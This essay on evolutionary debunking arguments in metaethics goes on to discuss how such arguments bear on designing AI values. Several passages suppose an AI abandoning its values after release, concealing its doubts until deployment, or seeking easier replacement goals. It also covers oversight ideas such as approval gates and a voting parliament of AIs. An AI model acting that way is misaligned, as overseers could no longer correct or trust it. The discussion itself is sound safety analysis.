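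Street asks realists how these evolutionary pressures relate to the moral truth. If there is no relation, trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by luck. If there is a relation, realists have to say that our ancestors survived partly because they could perceive moral truths. Street thinks this is poor science. A parent who feels that a child's cry demands a response will leave more descendants, and we can explain this without assuming that the parent perceived a moral truth.

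One realist reply is that people can correct their evolved values by reasoning. Street answers that we can test a value only against our other values, so if evolution has distorted all of them, the test is distorted too. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some people conclude they should impoverish themselves to help distant strangers, or that everyone should stop having children. It is hard to see how selection could have pushed anyone towards those conclusions, so reflection can evidently lead people far from the values evolution gave them, though this doesn't show that it leads them closer to the truth.

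Other realists reject different parts of the argument:

- Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the idea that our moral attitudes track moral facts, and argues that the three main objections to it fail.
- Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, picks one claim about value and argues that realists can accept one side of the dilemma if the claim is true and the other side if it is false.
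- A Harvard course handout, *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), sets out the common reply that the argument proves too much. If it shows that reasons for action depend on our attitudes, it should show the same about reasons for belief, which would presumably include our reasons for believing the argument.
- *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* questions whether natural selection produced morality in the way Street and Joyce suppose. Some philosophers think this hardly matters, because any cause unconnected with the truth would do. Hopster (2018), in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism*, disagrees and argues that the strength of the argument depends on the biological details.

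None of these replies has ended the debate. Evolutionary arguments against particular moral beliefs are easier to check than arguments against all moral beliefs. For example, most people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push a large man off a bridge to stop it. The psychologist Joshua Greene attributes the difference to an evolved alarm at violence at close range, and concludes that this alarm is a poor guide to what is right. The encyclopedia suggests changing the second case so that a switch drops the man off the bridge. If people still object, closeness can't be the whole explanation.

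Street concludes that values depend on the attitudes of those who hold them. On one such view, an agent has whatever reasons would survive its own careful reflection. This may justify human values despite their evolutionary origin, but a machine that wanted only paperclips might never find a reason to spare us, however long it reflected. If moral realists are right, there is a moral truth the machine could discover, but it could know that truth and still not care about it.

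### Why would AI designers have to deal with this?

Dale and Saad argue that debunking arguments matter whatever standard designers want an AI to follow. If the AI should do what people want, they may want it to consider the best evidence, including evidence about where their values came from. If it should follow the result of a vote, the arguments may change how people vote. If it should do what is morally right, the arguments bear directly on what is right. Even an unsound argument could matter, by lowering people's confidence in a value or persuading an AI to abandon it.

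An AI that first encountered these arguments after its release could drop values that had seemed secure in testing. Hiding the arguments from it probably wouldn't work, because their premises are scattered through the ordinary data that AIs learn from, and an AI that noticed the arguments were missing might conclude that people were hiding a good reason to change its values. Training it to respond to some of the arguments also has risks. It might put off examining its doubts until after its release, like a child in a strict religious family who waits until she leaves home to examine hers. It might look for arguments for replacing its goals with easier ones. Or it might notice that people chose its values and decide to debunk those too.

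Dale and Saad find no common training method sufficient. Experts disagree, so an AI can't simply imitate them, and people without special training are poor judges of its answers. Splitting an argument into small parts for many copies of an AI to check may miss how the parts depend on each other. Dale and Saad would rather have an AI that changes its values too little than too much, because responding badly to a debunking argument could make a safe AI dangerous, while responding correctly wouldn't make a dangerous one safe. So they want AIs whose mistakes people can correct, perhaps by having the AIs ask for approval before high-stakes actions.

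They also sketch a parliament of AIs with different moral outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. In the proposed test, researchers give the members fabricated evidence that debunks the belief that premature death is bad. The members then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget. The person is in fact imaginary, and a single vote against is enough to block the killing.

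If each of three members had a 10 per cent chance of being fooled, independently of the others, all three would be fooled only once in 1,000 trials. But if they shared the same weakness, all three could be fooled in as many as 100 of those trials. That is a real danger in Dale and Saad's example, where all three members are versions of GPT-4, though Dale and Saad also suggest using different architectures and training data. And a parliament that does nothing when its members disagree would be of little use in an emergency.

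### What changes if we debunk loyalty to our own group?

Suppose a government's AI has enough money to save either 10 people at home or 50 abroad. The country's citizens value one compatriot's life as much as the lives of 10 foreigners. The AI therefore scores the first option at 100 and the second at 50, and spends the money at home.

Suppose people learn that this preference comes from parochial altruism, which spread because it helped groups win wars. If they give it up completely, the option at home scores 10 and the one abroad scores 50, so the money goes abroad. But a debunking argument usually lowers confidence in a value without disproving it. If the AI gives equal odds to the old weight of 10 and a weight of 1, the average weight is 5.5, and the option at home scores 55, which is still higher than 50. If its confidence in the old weight falls to 40 per cent, the option at home scores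 46, and the money goes abroad. This method treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts, and it assumes that the two moral views measure value on the same scale, which philosophers dispute.

The argument's effect also depends heavily on what the designers told the AI to follow. If the AI must do what citizens want, and they still prefer their compatriots after learning where that preference came from, the argument doesn't change what the AI should do. Dale and Saad suggest that a procedure for combining people's preferences might exclude those of people whose loyalties are thoroughly debunked. That seems drastic, since few of us could be sure that our preferences would still count.

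Even if the argument succeeds, it would remove only one reason for preferring fellow citizens. A government may also have promised to protect its citizens, who may have paid taxes on that understanding. *Waser's 3 Goals of Morality* would allow distinctions between "us" and "them" only when those distinctions help everyone achieve their goals. A rule that each country looks after its own people first might sometimes meet this condition, such as when local officials know best who needs help.

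If we don't debunk the preference, the AI has a reason to keep it, but other countries may build AIs with the same loyalty to their own citizens. Debunking it could have consequences that are harder to accept. Dale and Saad cite an argument that people's preference for their own species comes from the same tribal tendencies, and an AI that accepted this might stop putting human interests ahead of those of other animals or AIs. It might then reject special concern for friends and family too, and Dale and Saad think doing so may be a mistake. Designers who hope to use these arguments to widen a machine's moral circle would need to know which preferences the machine would end up rejecting.

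### Copy our values, the process behind them or the parts we endorse?

Unlike debunkers, who worry about keeping too much of what evolution gave us, Sotala and Yampolskiy worry about keeping too little. They doubt that Hall's evolutionary invariants could preserve the full complexity of human values, or even human survival. People care about friendship, music, privacy and much else, and any short list of principles leaves something out. Competition might preserve honesty among machines if honest ones found more partners, but it would give them no reason to care whether people still had music. Natural selection produced people who love music, but that doesn't mean competition between machines would protect that love.

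Engineers could try to preserve more by copying human values as they are. An AI would watch what people do, work out what they want and help them get it. The government's AI would then learn the tenfold preference for compatriots, along with any cruelty and confusion in people's choices. An addict may want a drug and also want to stop wanting it, but his behaviour may show only the first desire.

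Engineers could instead copy the process that produced human values, for example by breeding AIs and keeping the most intelligent and most moral of each generation. Sotala and Yampolskiy think this gives people only crude control, because an AI might share human values only in the situations they tested. They quote an example from Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom of a rule that permits painlessly killing someone who would die within a microsecond anyway, to achieve some other good. The rule sounds harmless, but an AI that could redefine its units of time might apply it to anyone. The breeders would also have to judge which AIs were the most moral, so they couldn't use the process to find out what morality requires.

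The remaining option is to copy only the parts of human values that we endorse, as Byrnes does when he leaves spite out of his design. Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" is a more ambitious version, in which an AI acts on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Such an AI would help the addict give up the drug, and it would favour compatriots only if people still endorsed that preference after learning its history and thinking it over. Sotala and Yampolskiy think that learning values this way is the most reliable long-term approach if anyone can make it work, but warn that there may be several valid ways to extrapolate and no objective reason to choose one. An AI that removed the inconsistencies from people's values might also change those values far more than it needed to.

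Street's point about contaminated tools also applies here, since people would be using some evolved values to judge others. But it is less serious here, because someone who rejects spite for the sake of kindness needn't claim to have found a truth that holds for every possible mind. Sotala and Yampolskiy want to guarantee only a few basic values, including the survival of humanity, the avoidance of unnecessary suffering and a ban on forcibly reprogramming people's brains. People who disagree about where ethics comes from could still agree on these. They would also have to make sure that an AI kept to these values when presented with a clever argument against them, because evolution can explain our horror of suffering at least as easily as our loyalty to a tribe.
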